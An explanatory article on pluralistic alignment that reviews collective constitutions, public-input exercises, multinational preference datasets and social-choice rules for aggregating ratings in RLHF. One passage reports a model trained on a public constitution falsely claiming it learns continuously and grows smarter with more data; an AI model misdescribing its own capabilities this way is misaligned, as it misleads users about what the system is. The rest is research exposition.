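| Match with Americans' survey answers (OpinionQA) | 2 to 3 points lower for every political group | Higher |

The Elo scores come from comparisons in which people talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred. The 22-point gap on harm is barely significant and corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. The paper calls this score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better. Anthropic describes the improvement in bias as "clear but small", and it was the only clear difference the team saw in its tests. Since the researchers trained one model per constitution,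 chance variation in training may explain part of that difference.

Surprisingly, the model trained on the public's principles gave survey answers less like the public's. The researchers attribute this to the model refusing opinion questions more often, in keeping with principles about impartiality. People may want a chatbot to stay out of politics even if they hold strong political views themselves. A model that follows the rules people endorse may therefore do badly at distributional pluralism.

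Individual answers suggest that the principles had some effect. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to give a view. The public model refused to write a "very scary" story, apparently because participants had endorsed a rule that the AI should not be scary. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model claimed to learn continuously and become smarter with more data, while the other model correctly answered that it could not. The public constitution includes a principle favouring responses that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". Participants probably wanted a system that improves, but the training method can only reward responses that make the system sound as if it improves.

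The researchers wrote the prompts for these examples to bring out differences, so the examples do not show how often a model follows its constitution. The researchers had no direct measure of that, and *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated whether such models follow specific principles. The researchers also trained both models on the same set of prompts, although some public principles had little to do with any prompt in it. Anthropic calls this "likely a mistake". A developer who changes the constitution should also check that each principle could affect the choice on some of the training prompts.

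### Inferring principles from judgments of examples

OpenAI sets out its rules for model behaviour in a document called the Model Spec. The company described pilot studies with around 1,000 people in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), then published the results of a public-input exercise of about that size in August 2025. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that participants ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts, explained their rankings, and scored or wrote criteria for a good answer. They did not read the Model Spec or vote on principles.

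The participants lived in 19 countries, and all could read English. About a third of the participants lived in the United States. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably differ. For each prompt, it generated three responses meant to cover different opinions and added a fourth from the existing model GPT-4o.

To compare people's choices with its rules, OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People's choices matched the model's ranking about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

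The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support than it may appear. OpenAI had previously trained the ranker on data related to human preferences, so its agreement with people may come partly from that training rather than from written rules that match their views. If the figure counts pairs of responses, random ranking would score 50%. An average of 80% could also mean either that everyone disagrees with a fifth of the rankings or that a minority disagrees with most of them. OpenAI left disagreement among participants for future research.

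The team used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed rules. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested changes to the Model Spec, and kept those that brought the ranker into closer agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed points that the automated method missed, such as how people wanted a model to treat indirect signs of suicidal intent, but this approach would be hard to scale to many more participants.

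OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting the rest. Changes to the highest-ranking rules were the least likely to succeed. The review was useful because someone comparing individual answers may not consider broader risks, such as whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. But OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals expressed what they had meant. The result is a company's policy informed by public judgments, and calling it publicly endorsed is less justified than it would be for a list of rules people voted on. However, people who judge examples can see what a rule would lead to, which Anthropic's participants could not.

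In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms it is investing in.

### Preference data from many countries

A developer can also skip the principles and train directly on people's choices between responses, provided the data include the people the model will serve. PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, records the preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries, with a focus on conversations about values. In the first turn of a conversation, participants compared responses from several of 21 language models, and in later turns they compared responses from the model they had preferred. The dataset keeps each person's choices separate, so a developer can group them in different ways.

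PRISM can show less about any one country than its number of countries suggests. An even spread would give 20 participants per country. Only the United States and the United Kingdom have demographically balanced samples, together covering 473 people, and just 1% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Each prompt has only one rater, so two people's choices may differ because they saw different prompts.

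Community Alignment, a later dataset from Meta, covers fewer countries in more depth. The comparison below uses figures from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the dataset.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 | 5 (US, France, Italy, Brazil, India) |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
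| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Balanced samples | US and UK, 473 people | All five countries, 2,215 people |

The 2,582 shared prompts are the most useful for studying aggregation rules because different people judged the same responses to them. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons, which helps separate a difference in values from a dislike of something like the formatting.

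### When the candidates are too alike

A comparison can reveal a disagreement only if the responses differ on the point in dispute. Suppose users tell a chatbot about a bereavement. Some would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If every reply they compare is secular, both groups will choose based on tone or length, and they will appear in the data to want the same thing.

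To find out how common this is, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, with four responses to each. The researchers chose three by hand, two expressing opposite values and one balanced between them. The fourth was the default answer of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers looked at two broad dimensions of values that earlier work had derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression.

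People's choices varied widely within every country, although the most common position was near the middle. The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 language models and had another model, GPT-4o, judge the values in their answers. In English, all 21 leaned almost entirely towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range. This comparison excludes cases where people chose the default Llama response, so it may overstate how dissatisfied they would be with an ordinary model.

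Developers usually obtain candidate responses by sampling a model several times, with some randomness in word choice. Among sets of four responses sampled this way, only 15% contained at least one expressing traditional values, and 30% contained at least one expressing survival values. If every response had the same independent chance of being traditional, 15% would imply a chance of about 4% per response. A developer would then need about 23 samples per prompt to include a traditional response 60% of the time, far more than a person can sensibly compare. Increasing the randomness did not reliably help, because different wording can express the same values.

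Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the share of sets with a response expressing traditional values to 60%, and the share with one expressing survival values to 53%, although the instruction named neither.

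They then tested whether this affected training by making three datasets from PRISM's prompts. One had candidates sampled independently from Llama, one had PRISM's original candidates from 21 models, and one had deliberately varied candidates from Llama alone. A GPT-4o judge chose the response in each pair that better expressed a given value, and the researchers trained models to follow those choices. Models trained on independently sampled candidates, including those from 21 models, beat the original model only about half the time when judged on that value. Models trained on the varied candidates from Llama alone won about 70 to 90% of the time.

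This training test used no human preferences. The same judge labelled the data and scored the results, and it applied a single value consistently, which few people do. The experiment shows that ordinary candidate responses can make a preference impossible to learn, but it does not show that a model trained on Community Alignment serves its users better.

In Community Alignment, the first turn of each conversation offered three deliberately varied responses and one default Llama response. OpenAI's exercise used a similar mix. The method still misses some disagreements, since 40% of the varied sets had no traditional response. A general request for diversity may also leave out a dispute that matters in one country but rarely appears in the model's training text. A developer who knows the likely disputes should check that the candidates include each side.

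### What merging raters discards

When several people rate the same response, a developer can keep every rating or merge them by majority vote or averaging. Merging applies an aggregation rule before training begins. After a majority vote, a 2–1 split looks the same as a unanimous decision, and the dataset no longer shows who was outvoted, so nobody can compute a worst-group score from it.

Raters often disagree. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples. Annotation error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports disagreement in about 85% of cases when 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated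 responses to gender-related prompts. That figure counts any difference on a five-point scale, even a single point.

Ali and colleagues also trained models of 1 to 14 billion parameters to be less toxic, using the same ratings either kept separate or merged in different ways. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote. Part of that gain may come from having more training data, since merging reduces 5,475 ratings to at most 1,761 labels. The test measured only toxicity, so it does not show that the models served dissenting raters better.

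A merged label can also hide agreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked people in Malaysia to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not and to give a reason. Participants could accept all three or none. The prompts covered topics such as religion, language and work, on which Malaysians from different backgrounds might answer differently. After filtering, the data covered 20 participants and 107 prompts, with three people rating each prompt.

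On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses each had the support of two or more of the three raters. Training on the winner alone would discard the other supported responses and treat them as failures. For example, on a prompt about the use of Malay in a private company, all three raters accepted a response giving practical corporate advice, and two also accepted one explaining the tension between national identity and office norms.

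The 79% figure is weak evidence about Malaysia or about why people accept several answers. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65%. If each rating independently had a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have two or more majority-supported responses. On a stricter test, Chua and colleagues found that 21.5% of prompts had more than one unanimously accepted response, compared with about 18% if ratings were independent. Both results are therefore close to what unrelated ratings with the same acceptance rate would produce. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they were responding to different and sensible considerations, but the published examples are only illustrations.

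Three raters are also too few to establish what a majority of any population thinks. If only 35% of people would accept a response, two or more of three randomly chosen raters will accept it 28% of the time. Of the 53 people who registered, 20 remained in the final data, and some age groups had a single member. Chua and colleagues present the study as a diagnostic exercise and make no claim about national opinion. They suggest that 79% is probably a lower bound, because random assignment may have given some prompts to people without the relevant background. With so few raters, however, the figure could be too high or too low.

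Chua and colleagues also argue that choosing winners distorted which responses looked popular. The response labelled A won 57 prompts and the one labelled C won only 14, though A had majority support on 79 prompts and C on 73. But 44 prompts had no single winner, so the researchers' tie-breaking may have produced much of that gap. They also found that participants who accepted more responses were no more likely to depart from the consensus. This is similarly uncertain because, with 20 people, the reported correlation of −0.09 is compatible with anything from about −0.51 to 0.37.

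The study's question format is still a useful model. Asking separately whether each response is acceptable takes little extra effort and shows whether the losing response was unacceptable or merely second best, which a forced choice alone cannot show.

Xu and colleagues recommend releasing each annotator's labels and information about the annotators, so that others can reweight the sample or study who disagrees. HelpSteer2 at first published only mean scores and later added individual ratings. But detailed records make people easier to identify, and Collective Constitutional AI left demographic data out of its analysis partly to protect privacy. A project that leaves out demographic data can still group participants by voting patterns, as Polis does, but it cannot check whether the model serves a particular ethnic or age group badly.

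## Choosing an aggregation rule

A developer who keeps each group's ratings separate has to choose a formula for combining them, usually the average, Nash or max-min rule. Ordinary training on pooled ratings has a built-in rule, and researchers have found several faults in it.

### Three rules applied to one example

Write $s_g(y)$ for group $g$'s score for response $y$, and $w_g$ for the group's share of the users. The rules are

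$$\text{average: } \sum_g w_g\, s_g(y) \qquad \text{Nash: } \prod_g s_g(y)^{w_g} \qquad \text{max-min: } \min_g s_g(y)$$

If all groups have equal weight, the Nash rule is the geometric mean, which ranks responses in the same order as the plain product.

Suppose groups A, B and C make up 50%, 30% and 20% of users, and each group scores three responses from 0 to 1. Each rule's choice is in bold.

| Response | A (50%) | B (30%) | C (20%) | Average | Nash | Max-min |
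|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | **0.70** | 0.62 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.66 | **0.64** | 0.4 |
| Z | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.5** |

The rules differ in how much they let A and B lose to help C. Moving from X to Y lowers A's and B's scores by 0.1 each and raises C's by 0.2. The average rule rejects this move because 80% of users lose and only 20% gain, which lowers the average. The Nash rule compares proportional changes. A loses 11% of its score and B loses 14%, but C's score doubles, which outweighs the other losses despite C's smaller weight. The max-min rule selects Z, which lowers A's score by another 0.3 and B's by another 0.1 to raise the lowest score by 0.1. It ignores the weights, so it would select Z even if C made up 1% of users.

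The rules give different winners with the numbers above, but they may not with real candidates. In Bakker and colleagues' trials, changing the rule made no reliable difference in the intended direction. The weights also reflect the mix of users at one point in time, and a different mix can change the winner.

Another option is to maximise the average subject to a floor that no group's score may fall below. A floor of 0.3 rules out X, so Y wins, while a floor of 0.5 leaves only Z. The max-min rule amounts to setting the floor as high as any response allows. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified model of preferences that a floor has the same effect as the average rule with extra weight on whoever the floor protects. In the example, Y draws level with X when C's weight doubles from 0.2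 to 0.4. A floor may be easier to debate in public than a weight, since people can more readily say what treatment they would find unacceptable than how much a group's interests should count.

### Two families, and two opposite meanings of alpha

Developers can also choose a point between the rules, using a formula with an adjustable parameter. Bakker and colleagues used the isoelastic family, which with population weights is

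$$W_\alpha(y) = \Big(\sum_g w_g\, s_g(y)^{1-\alpha}\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the average rule. It approaches the Nash rule as $\alpha$ approaches 1 and the max-min rule as $\alpha$ goes to plus infinity.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, proposed a log-exponential family. With the same weights it is

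$$L_\alpha(y) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \log \sum_g w_g\, e^{\alpha s_g(y)}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this formula also becomes the average rule, but here it becomes max-min as $\alpha$ approaches minus infinity. As $\alpha$ approaches plus infinity, it gives the score of the most satisfied group. The Nash rule belongs to this family only if the scores are already logarithms, because averaging logarithms ranks responses in the same order as multiplying the original numbers.

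In the three-group example, the two families switch from one response to the next at these settings.

| Chosen response | Isoelastic α | Log-exponential α |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 to 0.7 | Above −1.5 |
| Y | 0.7 to 7.7 | −15.4 to −1.5 |
| Z | Above 7.7 | Below −15.4 |

If a developer reads that $\alpha = 10$ protects the worst-off group and uses that value in the log-exponential formula, the result will be X, the response that group C likes least. Training would not reveal the mistake, so it is worth first testing any implementation on a small example with a known answer.

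Changing the rating scale also affects the families differently. If every group rated on a scale of 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the log-exponential thresholds would shrink to −0.015 and −0.154, while the isoelastic ones would not change. But the isoelastic formula needs positive scores, and reward models often produce negative ones.

### Why scores must be comparable between groups

Multiplying all of C's scores by 2.5 gives 0.5, 1.0 and 1.25, as if C had answered on a longer scale. Nobody in C has changed their mind, and C's ranking of the responses and the ratios between their scores stay the same.

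The average rule now picks Y (0.78, against 0.76 for X and 0.65 for Z). The max-min rule also picks Y, because Y's lowest score is now 0.6 (from B), while the lowest for both X and Z is 0.5. The Nash rule still picks Y, since the change multiplies every response's total by 1.2.

The Nash rule still isn't safe with arbitrary scores. If C's original scores all rise by 0.5 instead, the Nash rule switches from Y to X (0.79 against 0.75). The max-min rule switches from Z to X, while the average rule's choice stays the same because every response gains the same amount. The Nash rule needs a meaningful zero for each group, the average rule needs a common unit, and the max-min rule needs both.

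Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, and their unit depends on how consistently a group chooses. A group that picks one answer over another 88% of the time has twice the fitted score gap of a group that picks it 73% of the time. The second group's members may care just as much but disagree among themselves, or they may have answered in a hurry. In either case, averaging the two groups' scores gives the second group half as much influence on that question as the first.

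Rescaling every group's scores to run from 0 to 1 changes the results. In the example, C's scores for X, Y and Z become 0, 0.67 and 1, A's become 1, 0.75 and 0, and B's become 1, 0.5 and 0. The max-min rule now picks Y instead of Z. The rescaled scores also depend on which responses are in the set. Adding a fourth response that only C hates, with a score of 0, would raise C's rescaled score for X from 0 to 0.4.

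A better fix is to ask a question whose answers mean the same thing in every group. The share of a group's members who find a response acceptable has a natural zero and the same unit in every group, and Polis multiplies shares of this kind. These shares do not measure how strongly members feel. Rating scales that describe each point in words, such as "somewhat disagree", record some of that strength of feeling, provided the groups use the words in the same way.

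### The rule inside pooled training

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled training implicitly uses the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how often they win against the others on average.

Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the proof. Suppose the developer has unlimited data covering all pairs equally, and that the reward model can give each response any score it likes. Training stops when changing a score slightly no longer reduces the loss. For each response $y$, that happens when

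$$\sum_z \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \sum_z P(y \succ z), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $y$ when $y is compared once with each response, and the right side is the number implied by people's choices. Comparing $y$ with itself counts as half a win on both sides. The right side determines the Borda count. The left side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

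Suppose that 60 of 100 people want a short answer to a question and 40 want a long one. The candidates are a short answer, a long answer, and a misspelt copy of the long answer. Everyone prefers the original long answer to the misspelt copy, but the 40 still prefer the misspelt copy to the short answer.

| Answer | Wins against short | Wins against long | Wins against misspelt | Mean win rate | Fitted score |
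|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| Long | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| Long, misspelt | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

The reward model ranks the long answer first. It predicts that people would choose it over the short answer 58% of the time, though 60% of them chose the short one. Without the misspelt copy, which is nobody's first choice, the short answer would have ranked first.

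This is a practical worry because language models produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues note that the number of versions in the data reflects how the developer sampled and filtered them as much as what anyone prefers. Exact copies are easy to remove, but near-copies like the misspelt answer are harder to find. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives a response less weight in the loss if many similar ones surround it. The developer must then choose how to measure similarity, and that choice can also affect the result.

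Taking a majority vote on each pair before training changes the rule again, even though it looks like data cleaning. The reward model then ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win, which is called the Copeland rule. This can change which response wins, and in the example it puts the short answer first.

One argument for the Borda count is that it tends to favour widely acceptable responses, though critics complain that this also rewards bland ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks responses by their average utility when the hidden differences between people follow the same pattern for every response. When its ranking differs from the ranking by average utility, it is often because the count discounts very strong preferences. This hurts the low-income students in the paper's college-advice example, but the researchers add that catering to the people with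 the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Misreporting

Under the Borda count, people can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the spelling example, the 60 people who want short answers can choose the misspelt answer whenever they compare it with the clean long one. If 21 of them do so, the long answer's mean win rate falls to 59.5% and the short answer wins with 60%. If all 60 do so, the reward model rates the misspelt answer above the clean long one (50% against 40%), though all 100 people prefer the clean one.

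Siththaranjan and colleagues took this incentive from voting theory and did not test whether annotators act on it. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence of its size in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. They used 1,297 real people's rankings of 20 films to simulate what would happen if everyone with the same favourite misreported together. Under pooled training, this raised the probability of the policy choosing that favourite by an average of 6.1 percentage points.

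Wojtowicz and colleagues find that, under special conditions, nobody gains by lying. They assume that people's utilities depend linearly on known features of the answers, that people always choose the answer they like better, and that the training questions match the ones in use. They also assume that the deployed model picks between two options with the probabilities the fitted scores imply. Pooled training then has the same effect on everyone's welfare as letting a randomly drawn annotator settle each question. This result does not cover the spelling example, because the policy there always gives the top-scoring answer. Developers usually train policies to favour high-scoring answers.

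Explicit rules can also reward misreporting. Under the average rule, C's members could get Y instead of X by inflating their scores, as the multiplication by 2.5 shows. Under the max-min rule, A could block Z by claiming to rate it 0.3. Y would then win, and A's members really score Y 0.8 and Z only 0.5. Paid annotators have little reason to misreport, but participants in a public consultation, or users whose ratings feed back into training, may have more.

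### Axioms that pooled training fails

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, tests rules against axioms, which are properties any sensible rule should have. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to reward models in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*.

The most basic axiom is unanimity. If everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response should get the higher score. The Borda count always satisfies this, but real reward models compute all scores from the same parameters, so raising one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report that the 2024 work studied reward models that are linear in a fixed set of features. It proved that, under the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad class of others, the trained model can score one response higher even when everyone prefers the other.

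Suppose a reward model can score answers only by length. If people mostly prefer longer answers, it will learn to reward length, and it will misrank any pair where everyone prefers the shorter answer. Real models use thousands of features, but they still have to fit all comparisons at once, and they can violate a unanimous preference if doing so has little effect on the total loss. Later work extended the result to more flexible models. These results prove that such failures exist, but they don't estimate how often a large reward model ranks answers against a unanimous preference.

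A second axiom from the same work, pairwise majority consistency, requires the final ranking to match the majority's pairwise choices whenever those choices form a consistent order. The reward model in the spelling example violates this axiom because it ranks long first, even though majorities prefer short to long and long to misspelt.

### Distortion: how much average utility is lost

A rule that fails an axiom may reduce users' utility a lot or hardly at all. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss. They suppose that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $\eta$ is how closely people's choices follow their utilities. (They write it as $\beta$, which RLHF formulas already use for the penalty.) A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best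 average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method's policy achieves. A distortion of 1 means that the method's policy is always optimal, and 2 means that users may get only half the average utility that was possible.

They prove that if each person supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

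| Precision η | How often people choose an answer that is better by 0.2 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Share of the best average utility guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 5 | 73% | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | 88% | 5.00 | 20% |

More precise choices make the guarantee worse because they contain less information about how strongly people prefer an answer. When people choose noisily, they pick a much better answer more often than a slightly better one, so the percentages partly reflect the strength of their preferences. Someone who always picks the better answer gives the same response whether the difference is trivial or huge.

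Pooled training does worse than this limit. For large $\eta$, its distortion is at least about $\eta$, twice the minimum, even without the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting model. With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially in $\eta$. If the developer draws the two responses in a pair jointly instead of independently, the distortion can be arbitrarily large whatever the value of $\eta$. These are worst-case figures, so they give little information about the loss in an ordinary population.

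*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a simpler case, in which utilities need not lie between 0 and 1. An option gives 70% of users a benefit of 1 and the other 30% a loss of 3, so users lose 0.2 on average. Under the usual choice formula, people still choose it 53% of the time, so pooled training favours it. If the loss is 10 instead of 3, people choose it 51% of the time and lose 2.3 on average.

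Aouad and colleagues also show that, for one convenient distribution of features, pooled training weights each person in proportion to the variance of their choices. On a single pair, someone who would choose either answer half the time has a variance of 0.25, and someone who is 99% sure has a variance of 0.0099, so the undecided person gets about 25 times the weight.

### Proposed replacements

**Nash learning from human feedback** does not use a single score. It searches for a policy that no rival can beat, meaning that people would prefer any rival's answers at most half the time. In practice, developers train the policy against versions of itself, using a model of people's preferences to compare the answers. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium of the game between policies. The method does not implement the Nash rule, which multiplies groups' scores.

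Nash learning picks the response that beats every other in head-to-head votes, if there is one. In the spelling example, it gives the short answer. Sometimes no response beats all the others. Suppose three equal groups rank three answers J–K–L, K–L–J and L–J–K. Two-thirds of people prefer J to K, two-thirds prefer K to L, and two-thirds prefer L to J. Nash learning then gives each answer a third of the time.

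Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion, even with the penalty. But this guarantee is about the worst case. In the 70/30 example, 53% of choices favour the harmful option, so Nash learning would pick it too.

Kim and colleagues object that if 50.1% of people prefer one of two answers, an unpenalised policy gives that answer every time under both pooled training and Nash learning. They want the probability of each answer to reflect the share of people who like it best, which is a form of distributional pluralism. Pairwise data give only an upper limit on that share, because if only 40% of people prefer an answer to some rival, at most 40% can have it as their favourite. **Population-proportional training** makes each answer's probability proportional to its worst head-to-head result. In the spelling example, the worst results are 60%, 40% and 0%,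 so the policy gives the short answer 60% of the time and the long one 40%, which matches people's first choices exactly.

The match gets looser with more candidates because the limits are less tight. Kim and colleagues prove that when there are $M$ answers, no method based on pairwise data can guarantee every answer more than $2/M$ of its fair share. This guarantee is very small for a language model, which has a vast number of answers to choose from. Their method also gives only modest protection against misreporting in the worst case, where a group with 20% of the population could push its answer up to 60%.

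In the film data, the proportional policy gave every film at least 49% of its fair share, while pooled training and Nash learning gave some favourites nothing. But people preferred its choice to a random film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% and 77% for the other two. Developers can adjust a setting to trade proportionality against how often people prefer the policy's choice. Tests on a language model with 3 billion parameters were less clear. The trade-off was obvious on invented questions about favourite colours, but the method differed less from DPO on more ordinary prompts, with GPT-4.1 used in place of human raters.

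Aouad and colleagues keep the single reward model and change only the loss. Their **sign estimator** trains the model to predict which answer the majority prefers, ignoring the size of the majority. They prove that this recovers the order of average utilities if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that for every person who likes a response more than average, another likes it less by the same amount. Economists often assume this symmetry, but their 70/30 example violates it. Most choices in that example favour the harmful option, so the sign estimator would make the same mistake as pooled training.

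The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on one person's answers to about 500 survey questions, with GPT-4o-mini supplying the preferences. Compared with pooled training, it cut the angle between the estimated and true average preferences from 63 to 41 degrees, and reduced how often the two disagreed about which answer was better on average from about 12% to 8%. These results are mildly encouraging because the simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, but they also didn't differ much from one another. Two chosen at random gave probabilities about 10 points apart on a typical pair of answers. The researchers did not train a policy on the result.

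All three methods give everyone the same policy, but a system that knows which groups a user belongs to can do better. Suppose half the users get a utility of 1 from one answer and 0 from the other, and the other half get the reverse. No single policy can achieve an average above 0.5, but one that knows each user's type can achieve 1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an algorithm that extends the best possible distortion guarantee to every group on a list at once, even when the groups overlap. On people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group got about 93% of the best available utility under this algorithm (an average distortion of 1.08), compared with 78% under Nash learning (1.28).

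The comparisons in that test were simulated from the ratings, and choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing an answer. The developer also needs about ten times as many comparisons overall to get the same accuracy for a group with 5% of the users as for one with 50%. The method doesn't help a developer who has to give everyone the same answer.

### Asking each person more

These replacements can work with a single comparison from each person, unlike the Nash and max-min rules. Suppose people divide evenly between two answers. Nobody may care which is chosen, or each half may strongly want its own answer. Under a rule that protects the least satisfied, there is reason to seek a compromise only in the second case, but one comparison per person produces the same data in both.

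A developer can distinguish people with strong views from indifferent people by asking each person about a second pair with the same trade-off. People with strong views will answer the same way again, while indifferent people will do so only half the time. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the different types of people under fairly mild conditions, after which a developer can apply any rule. Asking people to pick the best of three answers also helps in theory, and the time they take to answer may indicate how much they care. The developer has to record which answers came from the same person, as PRISM and Community Alignment do.

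### The case for and against an explicit rule

Wojtowicz and colleagues, like Freedman, argue for choosing the rule openly, because writing down the weights and floors makes their consequences "explicit and contestable". In the three-group example, C's members can see that the average rule left them with 0.2 and can argue for a floor or a larger weight, whereas a pooled reward model would not show them that number.

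An explicit rule also lets a developer estimate how much protecting the worst-off people lowers average welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues did this for 2,387 annotators in Community Alignment, using a simple model of each person's preferences. Under both the average rule and pooled training, some people would be worse off than if the system chose between answers at random. A floor on each person's welfare removed these cases but lowered the average, and most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people. The study calculated these welfare figures from the fitted preferences of real annotators and did not train a language model.

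The main argument against relying on an explicit rule is that no rule meets every reasonable requirement. Kim and colleagues prove that a rule can't both give each answer a share tied to its support and always choose an answer that beats every other by majority vote. In the spelling example, the first requirement gives the long answer a share because 40 people want it, while the second always selects the short answer because a majority prefers it. Letting a randomly chosen person decide removes the incentive to misreport, but Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can lose almost all the achievable average utility when a few people care intensely and the rest barely care. Publishing the formula shows which requirement the developer gave up but doesn't resolve the conflict.

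A formula can also look more exact than it is, because the group scores are estimates, their units may not match, and someone chose the group boundaries. A developer who tries several rules after seeing the results can pick the one that favours a preferred answer and present it as a principle. Fixing the rule before training limits this but doesn't settle who should choose it, which Wojtowicz and colleagues call a governance question.

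The developer can make that choice easier to challenge by recording, for a sample of disputed prompts, which response each of the other rules would have picked and how each group scored that response. For the three-group example, the record would show that Y was available and would have doubled C's score while lowering A's and B's by 0.1 each.

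## Training a model with a fixed rule, and what comparisons of rules have found

A developer who has chosen a rule must also decide at which stage to apply it. The stage affects what the rule can achieve and how much work it takes to change later. Few studies have compared rules by training models with them, and the most recent comparisons use small models that answer survey questions.

### Four places where a rule can act

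| Where the rule acts | What the developer trains | What changing the rule later requires |
|---|---|---|
| Merging labels | One model, on the merged labels | Merging the original labels again, if they still exist, and retraining |
| Combining rewards | One reward model per group, then one policy | Retraining the policy with the same reward models |
| Combining policies | One policy per group | Changing the weights in the mixture |
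| Choosing among finished responses | One reward model per group, with any policy | Changing the formula before the next request |

Merging labels needs no new training code, but it is hard to undo and can implement a different rule from the one the developer intended. Shirali and colleagues looked for a merging method that reproduces the average rule. In their method, every group labels every pair, and the developer keeps only the pairs on which all groups agree.

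Suppose three groups each prefer the first of two responses 60% of the time. All three choose the first 21.6% of the time and the second 6.4% of the time. A developer who keeps only the pairs on which all three agree therefore keeps 28% of the data and discards 72%. Of the pairs kept, 77% favour the first response. In the Bradley–Terry model, 60% corresponds to a score gap of 0.41 and 77% to a gap of 1.22, which is the sum of the three groups' gaps, so dividing it by three gives their average. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any loss that trains a policy directly, and reliably finds the optimum under the average rule, must ignore every pair on which the groups disagree.

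As a less wasteful approach, they suggest training a reward model for each group, averaging the scores, using the averages to relabel the data, and running DPO on the new labels. If the developer later wants a different rule, the reward models can be reused, but the relabelling and DPO have to be repeated.

Most of the methods below **combine rewards**. During reinforcement learning, each group's reward model scores every response, and the rule turns those scores into the single reward used for training. The rule can therefore influence what the policy learns to write. After training, however, the policy contains only the combined result, so changing a weight in the rule means another training run.

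**Combining policies** postpones the choice of weights until after training. In the ideal solution of RLHF, a policy trained for one group multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Raising each group's policy to the power of that group's weight and multiplying the results therefore gives the same policy as training on the weighted average reward. If there are only two possible answers, and group A's policy gives the first 90% of the time and group B's gives it 20% of the time, equal weights yield 60%. Changing the weights to 0.7 and 0.3 raises this to 75% without retraining.

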